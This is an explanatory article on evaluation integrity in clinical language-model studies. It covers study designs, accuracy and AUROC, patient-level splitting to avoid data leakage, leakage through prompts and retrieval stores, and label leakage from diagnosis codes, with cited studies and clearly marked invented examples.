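# Reproducibility and evaluation integrity in clinical language-model studies: data leakage, external validation and model versions

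## What clinical language-model studies claim and what can make the claims fail

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. People use LLMs to answer questions and to summarise and classify documents. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers have published thousands of papers testing language models on most kinds of medical work, from licensing exams to emergency triage. The central claim is usually a measure of performance, such as that the model answered 90% of the questions correctly or identified most of the patients who later died. Clinicians and hospitals that want to act on such a result need to know how the researchers produced it, because several common mistakes inflate results and readers can't detect them from the result alone.

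### How a model learns and how researchers query it

Language models are trained on text split into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Unreal!", which may split into "Un", "real" and "!". At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to give the correct next token a slightly higher probability. After hundreds of billions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text, including text that ends in a question. Developers often keep their training text secret, so outsiders usually cannot check whether it included a particular exam question or case report.

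A hospital can fine-tune a model by training it further on the hospital's own examples, each a note paired with the right answer. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. A prompt is the text a user sends, including the instruction, the question and perhaps a patient's note. The model produces its answer token by token, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

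Researchers do better to query these models through an API, an interface that lets a program send queries, than through a chat window. An API gives them more control over the settings and lets them send each case as a fresh query. A chat session retains earlier exchanges, and McKinney and colleagues warn that earlier cases can influence later answers.

The name "GPT-4o" covers several releases, so two teams that both write "GPT-4o" may have tested different models. A snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is a single release that is dated and fixed.

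To measure performance, a team needs a test set of cases with known answers, which it keeps aside until the end. These cases should be separate from the training data and from the tuning data, which the team uses to choose settings or try out prompts. Data leakage occurs whenever information that would be unavailable in real use reaches the model before or during the test.

### Five kinds of study

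The simplest kind of study gives exam questions to an off-the-shelf model and counts the correct answers. In a *Nature Medicine* comparison covered in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Google's Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing-exam questions correctly.

Written case vignettes are more demanding than multiple-choice questions because the model has to produce a diagnosis without a list of options. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview 143 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored the model's lists of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. But in a published case, a physician has already chosen which findings to include.

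Real patient records have not been tidied in this way. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* covers 39,375 emergency patients at one university hospital in Thessaloniki. Seven models assigned each patient an urgency level, and the best matched the treating physician's level 61.7% of the time.

Some teams train a model on hospital notes. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Oermann and Chen (2025) trained a family of models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of New York hospital records and 627 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned the models on five prediction tasks. One task was to predict from an admission note whether the patient would die during that hospital stay. For this they paired 566,748 admission notes with the outcome of each stay. They used 334,515 notes for training, 41,814 for tuning and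 41,815 for a first test, and kept two further test sets from later dates.

The fifth kind is a trial with clinicians or patients that tests what people do with the model. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation (2026)* randomly assigned people to three arms. Two arms got a structured LLM agent to help them prepare for a medical appointment, and the third got a chatbot with minimal instructions. Trials can overturn what the other designs suggest. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models (2025)*, a review of 39 medical benchmarks, cites randomised evidence that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians.

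In the same review, leading models score 84% to 90% on exam-style benchmarks and 45% to 69% on benchmarks closer to practice. A newer benchmark, BRIDGE, shows a similar drop. *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that top models can score about 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on real clinical text. These comparisons mix tasks of different difficulty with different scoring rules, so the gap does not measure any single thing. It is still wide enough that nobody should assume a model will perform as well in clinical practice as it does on exams.

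### How much of each kind there is

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,704 (37%) used exam-style tasks, 1,857 (40%) used simulated scenarios, and only 1,048 (23%) used real patient data. Nineteen of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomised trials. At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample smaller than 30. Even with 30 cases, a model that gets 24 right scores 80% with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. Language models helped with the review, so the category counts may reflect some of those models' errors.

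In a later and much larger count, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) mapped 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026. Output grew from 52 records in the first quarter to 2,346 in the last. They classed 296 records (2.5%) as randomised, controlled or prospective: 84 randomised trials, 4 other clinical trials and 208 observational studies.

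The totals differ mainly because Bin Tareaf and colleagues kept reviews and commentaries, searched fourteen subject areas that include governance and research support, and covered nine more months, when output was highest. The percentages differ because Chen and colleagues classified studies by data source, while Bin Tareaf and colleagues classified them by design, using PubMed's publication-type tags. A study that runs a model on last year's patient records counts toward the 23% because it uses real patient data, but it counts toward the 2.5% only if an indexer tagged it as observational. Bin Tareaf and colleagues think that late or missing tags make their figure too low. The trial counts also differ in scope. Chen and colleagues' 19 trials all fall within the real-data group, whereas the PubMed tags behind the 84 would also pick up a trial that randomised physicians to solve written cases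 with or without a model.

On either count, strong designs are rare, and many of the trials that do exist tested models whose developers had already moved on.

### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

Suppose a model predicts, for each of 10,000 hospital admissions, whether the patient will die before discharge. In 200 of them the patient dies. That is 2%, close to the 1.9% in the New York notes. These counts are invented:

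| | Patient died | Patient survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted death | 150 | 490 | 640 |
| Model predicted survival | 50 | 9,310 | 9,360 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right, (150 + 9,310) / 10,000 or 94.6%. Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model flagged, 150 / 200 or 75%. Specificity is the share of survivors that the model did not flag, 9,310 / 9,800 or 95%.

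Accuracy is the least useful of the three measures here. A program that predicts survival for every patient is 98% accurate, which is higher than the model, but it misses every death. Yet researchers mostly report accuracy. *A systematic review of large language model (LLM) evaluations in clinical medicine (2025)*, which covers 761 studies, counts 419 uses of accuracy as a measure, 31 of sensitivity and 30 of specificity.

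Sensitivity and specificity depend on a threshold, because many models give a risk score and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as "will die". In the example, a lower threshold might catch 90% of the deaths but reduce specificity to 85%, raising the number of false alarms from 490 to 1,470. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. Each of the 200 patients who died can be paired with each of the 9,800 who survived, and the AUROC is the share of these 1,960,000 pairs in which the patient who died had the higher score, with ties counting half. A model that guesses at random has an AUROC of about 0.5, and one that scores every patient who died above every survivor has an AUROC of 1. Models with similar AUROCs can still behave differently in use. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, a study of 288 emergency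 encounters, found that commercial models had broadly similar ranking ability but different thresholds when they had to answer yes or no.

Jiang and colleagues scored each patient by the probability that the language model gave to the answer "yes" relative to "no". They could not get these probabilities from their copy of GPT-4o, so they asked it each question ten times at a temperature of 1 and counted the answers. Ten yes-or-no answers allow only eleven possible scores, so many patients have the same score.

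### Three questions about one number

Readers tend to ask whether a result is "reliable", which combines three questions: whether the number can be repeated, whether it fairly measures what the authors say it measures, and whether it holds for other patients.

Whether a result is repeatable, fairly tested and valid at other hospitals are separate questions. A team can store an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), set the temperature to zero and get the same wrong AUROC every time because half of the test patients were also in the training data. Another team may carefully test a commercial model that the vendor later withdraws, leaving nobody able to check the result. In a third study, the result may be both repeatable and fairly tested, but the model may perform much worse at another hospital.

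The study by Brodeur and colleagues shows that the answers can differ from one question to another within a single paper. It does fairly well on repetition, because it gives the exact snapshot used for the vignettes, o1-preview-2024-09-12, and states that the model was accessed through the API. About a third of the medical papers that name a model identify no version in the title or abstract.

It is harder to tell whether the test was fair, because the journal cases were public and the model might have been trained on them. The model scored 79.8% on cases from before the end of its training data and 73.5% on later ones, with no significant difference (p = 0.59). But those percentages imply only 34 cases in the later group, which is too few to rule out a gap of ten points or more.

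The team also tested the later o1 model on 79 real emergency patients. At triage it reached the exact or a very close diagnosis in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for two attending physicians. (The version published in *Science* in April 2026 has 76 cases and 67.1%, according to epocrates, so anyone who quotes the result should give the version.) Co-author Adam Rodman said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model works with "the messy real-world data of the emergency department". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning, praised the paper but objected to the press release in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, because the physicians and the model had given second opinions on a diagnosis, not made decisions in real time. He is right, and the team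 itself calls the emergency experiment a proof of concept.

All the emergency cases came from one hospital in Boston, so the results may not hold for patients elsewhere. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same at another hospital, a flagged patient's risk of death can differ. In the table above, 150 of the 640 patients flagged as likely to die (23%) did die. Jiang and colleagues also used notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, and 10.55% of the patients in that sample died. In a unit with that death rate, about 64% of flagged patients would die if sensitivity and specificity were unchanged. Usually they change too. Measuring that change requires external validation, which tests the finished, unchanged model on patients from a different place than those used to develop it.

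### An invented study

A hypothetical team at one teaching hospital collects 50,000 admission notes for 36,000 patients, dated 2019 to 2023. It shuffles the notes and assigns 35,000 to training, 5,000 to tuning and 10,000 to the test. It fine-tunes "GPT-4o" through the vendor's API to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The table shows the test counts, and the AUROC is 0.95. The team also reports that the original model scores above 90% on licensing-exam questions, and concludes that its system can identify on admission which patients are at high risk of death.

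Nothing about 0.95 looks suspicious. Jiang and colleagues got up to 0.942 on the same task from models with no fine-tuning at all. So a reviewer has to look for trouble in the methods, and there are a good many places to look:

- The outcome may shift within the paper. Jiang and colleagues write "30-day mortality" in their abstract, but their methods define the outcome as death in hospital. A patient who goes home and dies on day 20 counts under one definition only.
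- The team shuffled notes when it should have shuffled patients. With 50,000 notes from 36,000 people, some people will have one note in training and another in the test.
- Doctors may have gone on editing the notes after admission. A version saved at discharge can mention comfort care, or the death itself. The team behind *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling (2025)* left out discharge summaries and anything written after the outcome for this reason.
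- The exam score may reflect memory. If the questions and answers were online before training, the model may have learned them there.
- Every test note comes from the same hospital and the same years as the training notes, so the result gives no evidence about another hospital or about next year.
- "GPT-4o" does not identify a snapshot.
- The authors give neither the prompt nor the temperature, and they ran the test once. They also leave out how they chose the threshold behind the 75% and the 95%. If they chose it on the test notes, both figures are probably too good.
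- The vendor may retire the model, and the fine-tuned version would go with it. After that, even the authors could not run the test again.

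## Keeping the same patient out of the training and test data

Shuffling notes, as the invented hospital team did with its 50,000 notes from 36,000 patients, produces patient overlap, meaning that records of the same patient are in both the training and the test data. Suppose 22,000 of the patients have one note and 14,000 have two. Since 70% of all notes go to training, a test note from a patient with two notes has a 70% chance that the patient's other note is in the training data. Patients with two notes account for 56% of the notes, so about 39% of the test notes (3,900 of 10,000) come from patients whose other note was used to train the model.

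When notes are split at random, patient overlap between the training and test data gets worse as the number of notes per patient rises. For example, if 1,000 patients have five notes each, a random 80/20 split puts 1,000 notes in the test set. A test note comes from a patient with no notes in training only if that patient's other four notes are also in the test set. The chance of that is 0.2^4, or 0.16%, so only about one or two of the 1,000 test notes would come from new patients. Splitting by patient instead, with 800 patients for training and 200 for testing, still gives 1,000 test notes but no overlap.

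Real collections often look like the second example. The training notes in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) number 378,035 and come from 26,948 patients, an average of 14 each. Only 3.9% of those patients had a single encounter. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease* covers 3,695 paragraphs of Chinese progress notes from just 66 patients. (That team did split by patient.)

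If the same patient's notes appear in both the training and test data, a model can learn to link details particular to that patient, such as a rare pair of diagnoses or one doctor's phrasing, to the patient's outcome. This raises the test score without improving predictions for new patients.

The mistake is older than LLMs. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 papers that had documented errors in machine-learning research across 17 fields. All 22 described leakage, which affected 294 studies in total. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound because most of the reviewers had read the studies' papers but not their code. They also reran the studies on predicting civil wars, in which complex models had reportedly done far better than logistic regression. The advantage disappeared when they corrected the leakage.

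### Splitting by patient, step by step

1. Attach a patient identifier to every note, image and visit. This can take some digging: for *Natural Language Processing-Based Triage of Superficial Soft Tissue Ultrasound Reports*, the team took it from the number at the start of each report's file name. An admission identifier won't do, because a patient who comes back gets a new one. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), the team split discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database, by admission and checked that the sets shared no admissions. That check cannot rule out shared patients.

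2. Split the list of patients, not the list of notes. *Long Short-Term Memory–GPT-4 Integration for Interpretable Biomedical Signal Classification* prints the routine in a box. List the unique patients, shuffle them with a fixed random seed, and give the first 70% to training, the next 15% to tuning and the rest to the test. Then collect all the records of each group, and confirm that no patient appears in two groups. The confirmation takes a line or two of code, and nobody should skip it.

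3. Search for duplicates and copied text across the groups. Clinicians routinely paste old text into new notes. In one dataset used for *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summarisation, 22% of the sentences in the discharge summaries also stood almost word for word in earlier notes from the same stay. A split by patient keeps such copies on one side. Near-identical text under two different patient numbers needs a human look, because it may be a hospital template or one person registered twice. If it is one person, both sets of records go to the same side.

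4. Only now fit anything that calculates a value from the data, and fit it on the training patients alone. Scaling uses a mean and a spread, imputation fills gaps with typical values, and feature selection keeps the inputs most closely related to the outcome. Resampling copies rare cases, or drops common ones, to balance the classes. The team then applies the fitted scaling, imputation and feature selection to the test patients unchanged and leaves the test set's own mix of cases alone. In cross-validation, where each group of patients takes a turn as the test set, the team has to refit everything in every round.

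Patient identifiers are sometimes removed before the data are split. *CARE* used public note collections without identifiers, so it looked for repeat patients by searching for near-identical personal histories. Removing the suspected repeats changed the measured risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. But nobody knows how many repeats the search missed, and *CARE* states that the result does not establish independence. It is much easier to keep a scrambled identifier until the split is done.

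Errors in step 4 differ in how much they distort results. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, deliberately made several of them while predicting traits from brain scans. Without leakage, their model failed to predict attention problems, with a correlation of 0.01 between predicted and true scores. When they selected features using all participants, including the test set, the correlation rose to 0.48. With thousands of candidate inputs, some will match the outcome in the test participants by chance, and selecting on everyone picks those out. Correcting for differences between scanning sites on the full dataset changed almost nothing, and adjusting for covariates the same way slightly reduced performance. A reviewer with limited time should check feature selection first.

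Resampling before the split is also dangerous, for a simpler reason: copies of the same note end up on both sides.

### Prompts, document stores and earlier training

Leakage can occur even when no model is trained, because many prompts include a few solved examples, and these may come from the same patient as the test case. Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked their own pipeline for this in *Prompting is not enough*. They wanted a model to label signs of shared decision-making in 21 recordings of surgical consultations with the families of 19 children. They kept the recording under test out of the examples, but two children had two recordings each, and for 3 of the 21 recordings the prompt contained a labelled example from the same child's other visit.

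Their other leak is harder to spot. Running an LLM is slow, so they ran it once, stored its answers and used them to train a second model, which combined the LLM's scores with those of a conventional classifier. No prompt included an example from the patient being assessed. But in 3 of the 19 test rounds, the prompts for the training patients had included labelled examples from the test patient, which influenced the answers used to train the second model. Modenesi and colleagues could not measure the effect and left the affected results out of their main analysis. Their remedy is to select the examples again in every round, using only that round's training patients. Trying out prompts on the test cases is also a leak, even when no patient appears in both the training and test data.

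Some systems search a store of documents and add the closest match to the prompt. In *TemMed-Bench* (2025), a benchmark on changes between chest X-rays, the same patient can be in both the test set and the store. For 185 of 2,000 test questions (9.25%), the top match came from the same patient. When the team excluded such matches for two models, the largest drop in accuracy was 0.65 points, from 69.90% to 69.25%.

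The team also argues that a doctor would want to see the patient's other films. That is right for earlier films, but a store that includes later visits supplies information nobody would have had at the time. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), from Stanford, avoids this problem by limiting the search for each question to notes written before the patient's admission note.

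The hospital's researchers also use the Stanford notes to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other teams then adapt. The benchmark team therefore drew its 75 patients from a group already reserved for testing. Test patients have to be set apart before the first round of training, because a split at the fine-tuning stage is too late if the hospital has already trained a language model on all of its records.

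### How much overlap inflates a result

The best-known measurement of this leakage comes from brain imaging. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained three networks to tell 100 people with Alzheimer's disease from 100 healthy people. The networks classified one slice of an MRI scan at a time. When the slices were divided at random between training and test data, accuracy was 94%, 97% and 99%. It fell to 66%, 66% and 69%, respectively, when all of each person's slices were kept in the same set.

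They then gave every subject a random label, which left nothing about the disease to learn. Accuracy was about 50% when the data were split by subject, as expected from chance, but still about 95% when they were split by slice. The networks can only have learned which slices came from the same head. The problem was worse in small samples, and with 34 subjects the first network scored 54% when split by subject and 99% when split by slice.

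Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, cite the 94% and 66% as their clearest evidence. They reviewed 44 studies and graded each for its risk of leakage:

| Leakage risk | Studies | Mean accuracy | Tested on independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 78.5% | 5 |
| Moderate | 11 | 91.3% | 2 |
| High | 6 | 97.1% | 0 |

This pattern is what one would expect if leakage inflates results. But the studies differ in their patients and tasks, so the 19-point gap between the top and bottom rows does not measure the effect of leakage the way the experiment by Yagis and colleagues does.

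The review's headline finding is that only 2 of the 44 studies met all three of its criteria: splitting by subject, testing on independent data, and controlling for confounders such as age, sex and scanner. Most of the failures were on the last two criteria, which 7 and 8 studies met. Twenty-seven studies had a low leakage risk, so the finding does not show that the other 42 leaked. Young and colleagues also report that the share of studies at high risk of leakage fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier figure comes from only three studies, two of them high-risk.

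Neighbouring MRI slices are an extreme case because they are nearly identical. The little evidence available for text shows smaller differences between random and patient-level splits. *Measuring Alliance and Symptom Severity in Psychotherapy Transcripts Using Bert Topic Modeling* reports correlations of 0.12 with random splits and 0.05 with patient-level splits for models based on what patients said, and 0.20 and 0.16 for models based on what therapists said. The confidence intervals overlap, so neither drop is certain. The team chose the random-split models for its explanation of what the models had learned because they "showed superior performance", but that explanation may reflect the leak.

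Having the same patient in the training and test data can lower test error because some records are nearly identical, or because the model has trained on other data from that person. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) separated these effects using recordings of how 165 people walk. The task was to forecast the next fraction of a second of signal. For one of the models, error was 0.123 when short windows of signal were split at random, 0.139 when no signal was shared but the same recordings appeared on both sides, and 0.196 when the people tested were not in the training data. Shared signal therefore explains a little under a quarter of the gap between the first and last figures. Among 54 people with more than one recording, including a different recording of the same person in training cut the error from 0.218 to 0.156.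 These are gait signals rather than clinical notes, but the results show that deleting duplicates is no substitute for splitting by patient.

Having the same patients in the training and test data can mislead researchers about model design even when it inflates accuracy only slightly. In *MalariaNet*, Hou, He and colleagues (2026) used 27,558 images of blood cells from only about 200 slides, one per patient. Splitting the data by slide lowered their model's accuracy from 97.1% to 95.6%. That drop is within the noise between runs, although accuracy fell for all eight models they tried. One design variant had seemed to improve accuracy at other sites by 7.0 points, but when they retrained it without the patient overlap, the gain was 1.8 points, give or take 5.5.

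### A case in which removing the overlap did not lower the scores

Katz, Dhankar and colleagues (2026) provide the best counter-example in *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*. They had 1,085 primary-care notes, 355 of which described a possible adverse drug event, from 998 patients in Manitoba. They split the data by note, with 868 notes for training and 217 for testing. Eighteen patients had notes in both sets, accounting for 18 test notes (8.3%). Four of these were among the 71 test notes that described such an event.

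To test whether the overlap mattered, they removed the 18 notes and scored nine models again on the remaining 199, averaging over five training runs. Their main measure was F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged notes that describe an event. If training on notes from the same patients had inflated the scores, F1 should have dropped. Instead, it rose for all nine models, by 0.53 to 1.95 points, and AUROC changed by between −0.001 and +0.016.

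So the overlap did no visible harm. But three of the nine systems had only followed instructions and never trained on these notes, and their F1 also rose, by 0.92 to 1.64 points. Leakage can't explain that rise. More likely, the 18 notes happened to be harder than the rest, which could hide a small benefit from overlap. Comparing the two groups allows for this. The six trained models gained 1.2 points on average and the other three gained 1.35, a negligible difference with 217 notes.

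The overlap also could not have raised accuracy much. If a model is right on 80% of the clean notes and all 18 leaked ones, its overall accuracy is 81.7%, so the overlap could have added at most 1.7 points. That limit does not apply to the example with five notes per patient. This check would not work there either, because removing the leaked notes would leave only one or two test notes. The only remedy would be to split the data again by patient and retrain. Katz and colleagues call a patient-level split the cleanest choice for future work.

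The effect of leakage depends on the share of test records leaked and on whether the outcome belongs to the person or to the visit. Every scan slice from a person with Alzheimer's disease carries the same label, so a model can predict the label by recognising the person. A drug reaction belongs to a particular visit, and only 7 of the 998 patients in Manitoba had more than one. Overlap also inflates results more when the real signal is weak. When Rosenblatt and colleagues duplicated 20% of their participants, the correlation rose by 0.28 for attention problems but by only 0.04 for age, which the scans already predicted well. Having relatives in both the training and test data matters much less than having the same person in both. In a dataset made up entirely of twins, splitting the pairs between the two sets changed the correlation for the same traits by no more than 0.04.

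Some teams defend patient overlap between training and test data as realistic. *Use of machine learning models to predict mechanical ventilation, ECMO, and mortality*, a study of COVID-19 admissions, treated each visit as independent and dropped the patient identifiers. It lists the overlap as a limitation but adds that hospitals do apply models to the same patient repeatedly. Kapoor and Narayanan do not count shared patients as leakage if the claim is about patients already in the training data. But a random split doesn't test that claim, because it can put a patient's second admission in the training set and the first in the test set. To support the claim, a team should train only on earlier visits and report results for returning and new patients separately.

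### Leaked results in meta-analyses

Data leakage in individual studies carries over into meta-analyses that pool their results. van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, rechecked a meta-analysis that compared brain MRI with ordinary clinical data for predicting whether depression treatment will work. They found signs of leakage in at least 20 of the MRI studies (45%) and 5 of the clinical ones (38%). The leakage came from selecting features on the whole dataset, not from patient overlap.

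The pooled measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a model predicts success for a patient who improves, divided by the odds that it does so for one who doesn't. A value of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance. Without the suspect studies, the ratio fell from about 12.6 to 7.5 for MRI (log odds ratio 2.53 to 2.02) and from about 5.1 to 3.7 for clinical data (1.62 to 1.32). MRI still performed better than clinical data, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

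Dropping a study does not correct it, and the studies that remain may differ in other ways. Van de Mortel and van Wingen add that many of the remaining MRI studies used a form of cross-validation that can overstate performance in small samples, so 7.5 may still be too high. Pooling more studies narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce this kind of error.

### What a paper has to state

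Many papers do not report enough detail to rule out patient overlap between training and test data. Helal, Regala and Rahman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy*, reviewed 15 studies with a median accuracy of 98.5%, and none reported separating training and test data by patient. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* reviewed work from before generative AI became widespread. Most training and test sets in that work came from "random splits", which could mean splitting by note or by patient.

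More encouragingly, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, rated 93.4% of 91 imaging studies from 2025 as having a low risk of leakage. However, they relied on what the papers reported, and their search required a term such as "data leakage", "bias" or "external validation", which favours authors who already think about the problem.

A reader can rule overlap out if the paper gives these facts:

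- the number of patients, as well as the number of notes, in each of the training, tuning and test sets
- whether the team shuffled patients, admissions or notes
- how it identified patients, and the result of the check for shared ones
- how it searched for duplicates, and what it did with them
- which data it used to fit scaling, imputation, feature selection and resampling
- which patients supplied the examples in the prompt and the documents in any searchable store, and the dates of those documents
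- whether any earlier round of training included the test patients

The first item matters most, and *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* reports it briefly. The study divided 1,427 notes from 95 patients into a training set of 58 patients (857 notes), a tuning set of 8 (103 notes) and a test set of 29 (467 notes), with no patient in more than one set. Reporting patient counts also shows that the test rests on 29 people, which readers could not tell from the number of notes alone.

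If the invented hospital team started again, its methods section could read: "We split 36,000 patients at random into training (25,200 patients, 35,012 notes), tuning (3,600 patients, 4,969 notes) and test sets (7,200 patients, 10,019 notes), and confirmed that no patient was in two sets. We searched for near-identical notes across the sets and found 14 pairs, all hospital templates. We fitted all preprocessing on the training set. Our prompts contained no example cases, the system did not search a document store, and the vendor had no access to our records before fine-tuning."

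## Removing inputs that already contain the outcome

Label leakage occurs when an input contains or implies the outcome the model has to predict, often because staff recorded the input after the outcome occurred. Splitting the data by patient does not prevent this, even when the split is perfect.

### One patient's record, hour by hour

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, describe an imaginary patient who comes to hospital with abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, the patient goes into septic shock (a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection), and several days later the patient's heart stops and the patient dies. The times in this table are invented:

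| Time since arrival | What happens | What enters the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The patient reports pain | Age, pulse, temperature, "unspecified abdominal pain" |
| 6 hours | A scan shows appendicitis | The scan report and the surgeon's note |
| 30 hours | Septic shock sets in | Low blood pressures, new drugs, a transfer to intensive care |
| 96 hours | The heart stops and the patient dies | The resuscitation record and the time of death |
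| 2 weeks | Coders read the signed notes | Final diagnosis codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest |

A model that predicts, two hours after arrival, whether the patient will die can use only the first row. But a researcher who downloads this admission years later may find all the diagnoses in a single list with no times. A model trained on that list can "predict" the death from the code for the cardiac arrest that caused it. It will do very well in the test, but no hospital could use it because the codes do not exist at hour 2.

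### Predicting death from billing codes alone

The codes in the last row are from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which US hospitals use for billing. Staff can revise them during a stay and finalise them only after discharge. Ramadan and colleagues trained models on ICD codes alone to find out how much the codes reveal about the outcome.

One study used MIMIC-IV data on 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients to one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The researchers split the admissions by date into training (70%), tuning (10%) and test sets (20%), and removed from the tuning and test sets anyone who also had an admission in the training set. They trained three standard models to predict death in hospital: logistic regression, and two models that combine many decision trees, random forest and XGBoost. The AUROCs were 0.976, 0.971 and 0.973, respectively. Published models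 with far more information about the same hospital's patients had performed worse.

Ramadan and colleagues report 8,573 deaths in the abstract and 8,417 in the results, and they don't explain the difference. Counting deaths by admission or by patient should give the same total, because a patient can die only once. Either count rounds to 2.0% of admissions and 4.7% of patients, so the percentages are safer to quote. Their preprint has the same two counts, but it lists age and sex as inputs along with codes, while the journal version lists only codes.

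Several of the most predictive codes can reveal the outcome. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. Bleeding around the brain with deep coma had the highest odds ratio, 390, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 29 to 5,284, so its exact rank means little. Palliative care was the most important code in the random forest, and a do-not-resuscitate order was the most important in XGBoost. Doctors and families often choose these when they already expect the patient to die.

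The code for a superficial injury to the cornea, which ranked 17th in XGBoost, is harder to explain. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors take the time to record such injuries only when a patient is stable, but this is a guess. The ranking does not show whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk, and corneal injuries are also common in sedated patients on ventilators.

Ramadan and colleagues did not train a second set of models only on diagnoses known at admission, so their experiment does not measure how much the codes inflate a result. Some of the 0.976 is surely legitimate, since a patient who arrives with advanced cancer is more likely to die than one who arrives with a sprained wrist.

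Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 much-cited prediction studies, half using MIMIC-IV and half using its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Ninety-two predicted an outcome during the same admission, and 37 of those (40.2%) used ICD codes as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns that these codes are assigned after discharge. They suspect that studies of private hospital data are at least as bad, but have no evidence for this.

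*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (December 2025) still predicts death in hospital from each MIMIC-IV admission's own diagnosis and procedure codes. The leak may matter less there because the paper studies how hospital data change over the years, but a hospital could not use the mortality model at the bedside.

A fair objection is that doctors know many diagnoses from the start. A patient with diabetes usually had it at the last visit too, and a broken leg is obvious within minutes. Ramadan and colleagues agree that chronic conditions carried over from earlier visits count as known. They object to taking diagnoses from the current admission's codes, because MIMIC's codes date from after discharge, whatever the diagnosis. A team that wants diabetes as an input can use the codes from earlier admissions, as long as nobody changed them later in a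 dispute with an insurer. A dated problem list would also work, but MIMIC does not include one. Since the review counted any use of same-admission codes, some of the 37 studies may have relied mostly on chronic conditions, with little inflation of their results.

US hospitals also mark whether each coded condition was present on admission. Keeping only the codes with that mark can still leave in diagnoses that were unknown at admission, because coders add the mark after they assign the code. The patient in the table had appendicitis on arrival, so that code would qualify, although nobody knew about the appendicitis until hour 6.

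### Why a rule against future data is not enough

The usual "no time machine" rule forbids any input from after the moment of prediction. In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue that avoiding leakage takes more nuance. They judge an input by the prediction's cadence, perspective and applicability, which are roughly when and how often the model runs, whether its prediction is prospective or retrospective, and which patients the model is for.

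Whether an input counts as leakage depends partly on how often the model runs. The septic shock at hour 30 is leakage for a model that runs once on arrival, but a model that updates the risk of death every hour can legitimately use it from hour 30 onwards and would be worse without it.

Inputs recorded before the outcome can still leak it if the prediction times are badly chosen. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives a common example from sepsis prediction. A team uses data from admission until sepsis begins for patients who develop it, but data from the whole stay for everyone else. A long time since admission and events that usually come shortly before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, then appear mostly in patients without sepsis. To avoid this, the team must set the prediction time by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as 24 hours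 after arrival for everyone.

The same inputs can support one claim about a model but not another. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 systematic review, found that many of the models it covered used laboratory values that help define kidney disease. Such a model can usefully sort existing records into patients with and without the disease, but its high AUROC is not evidence that it could detect the disease early.

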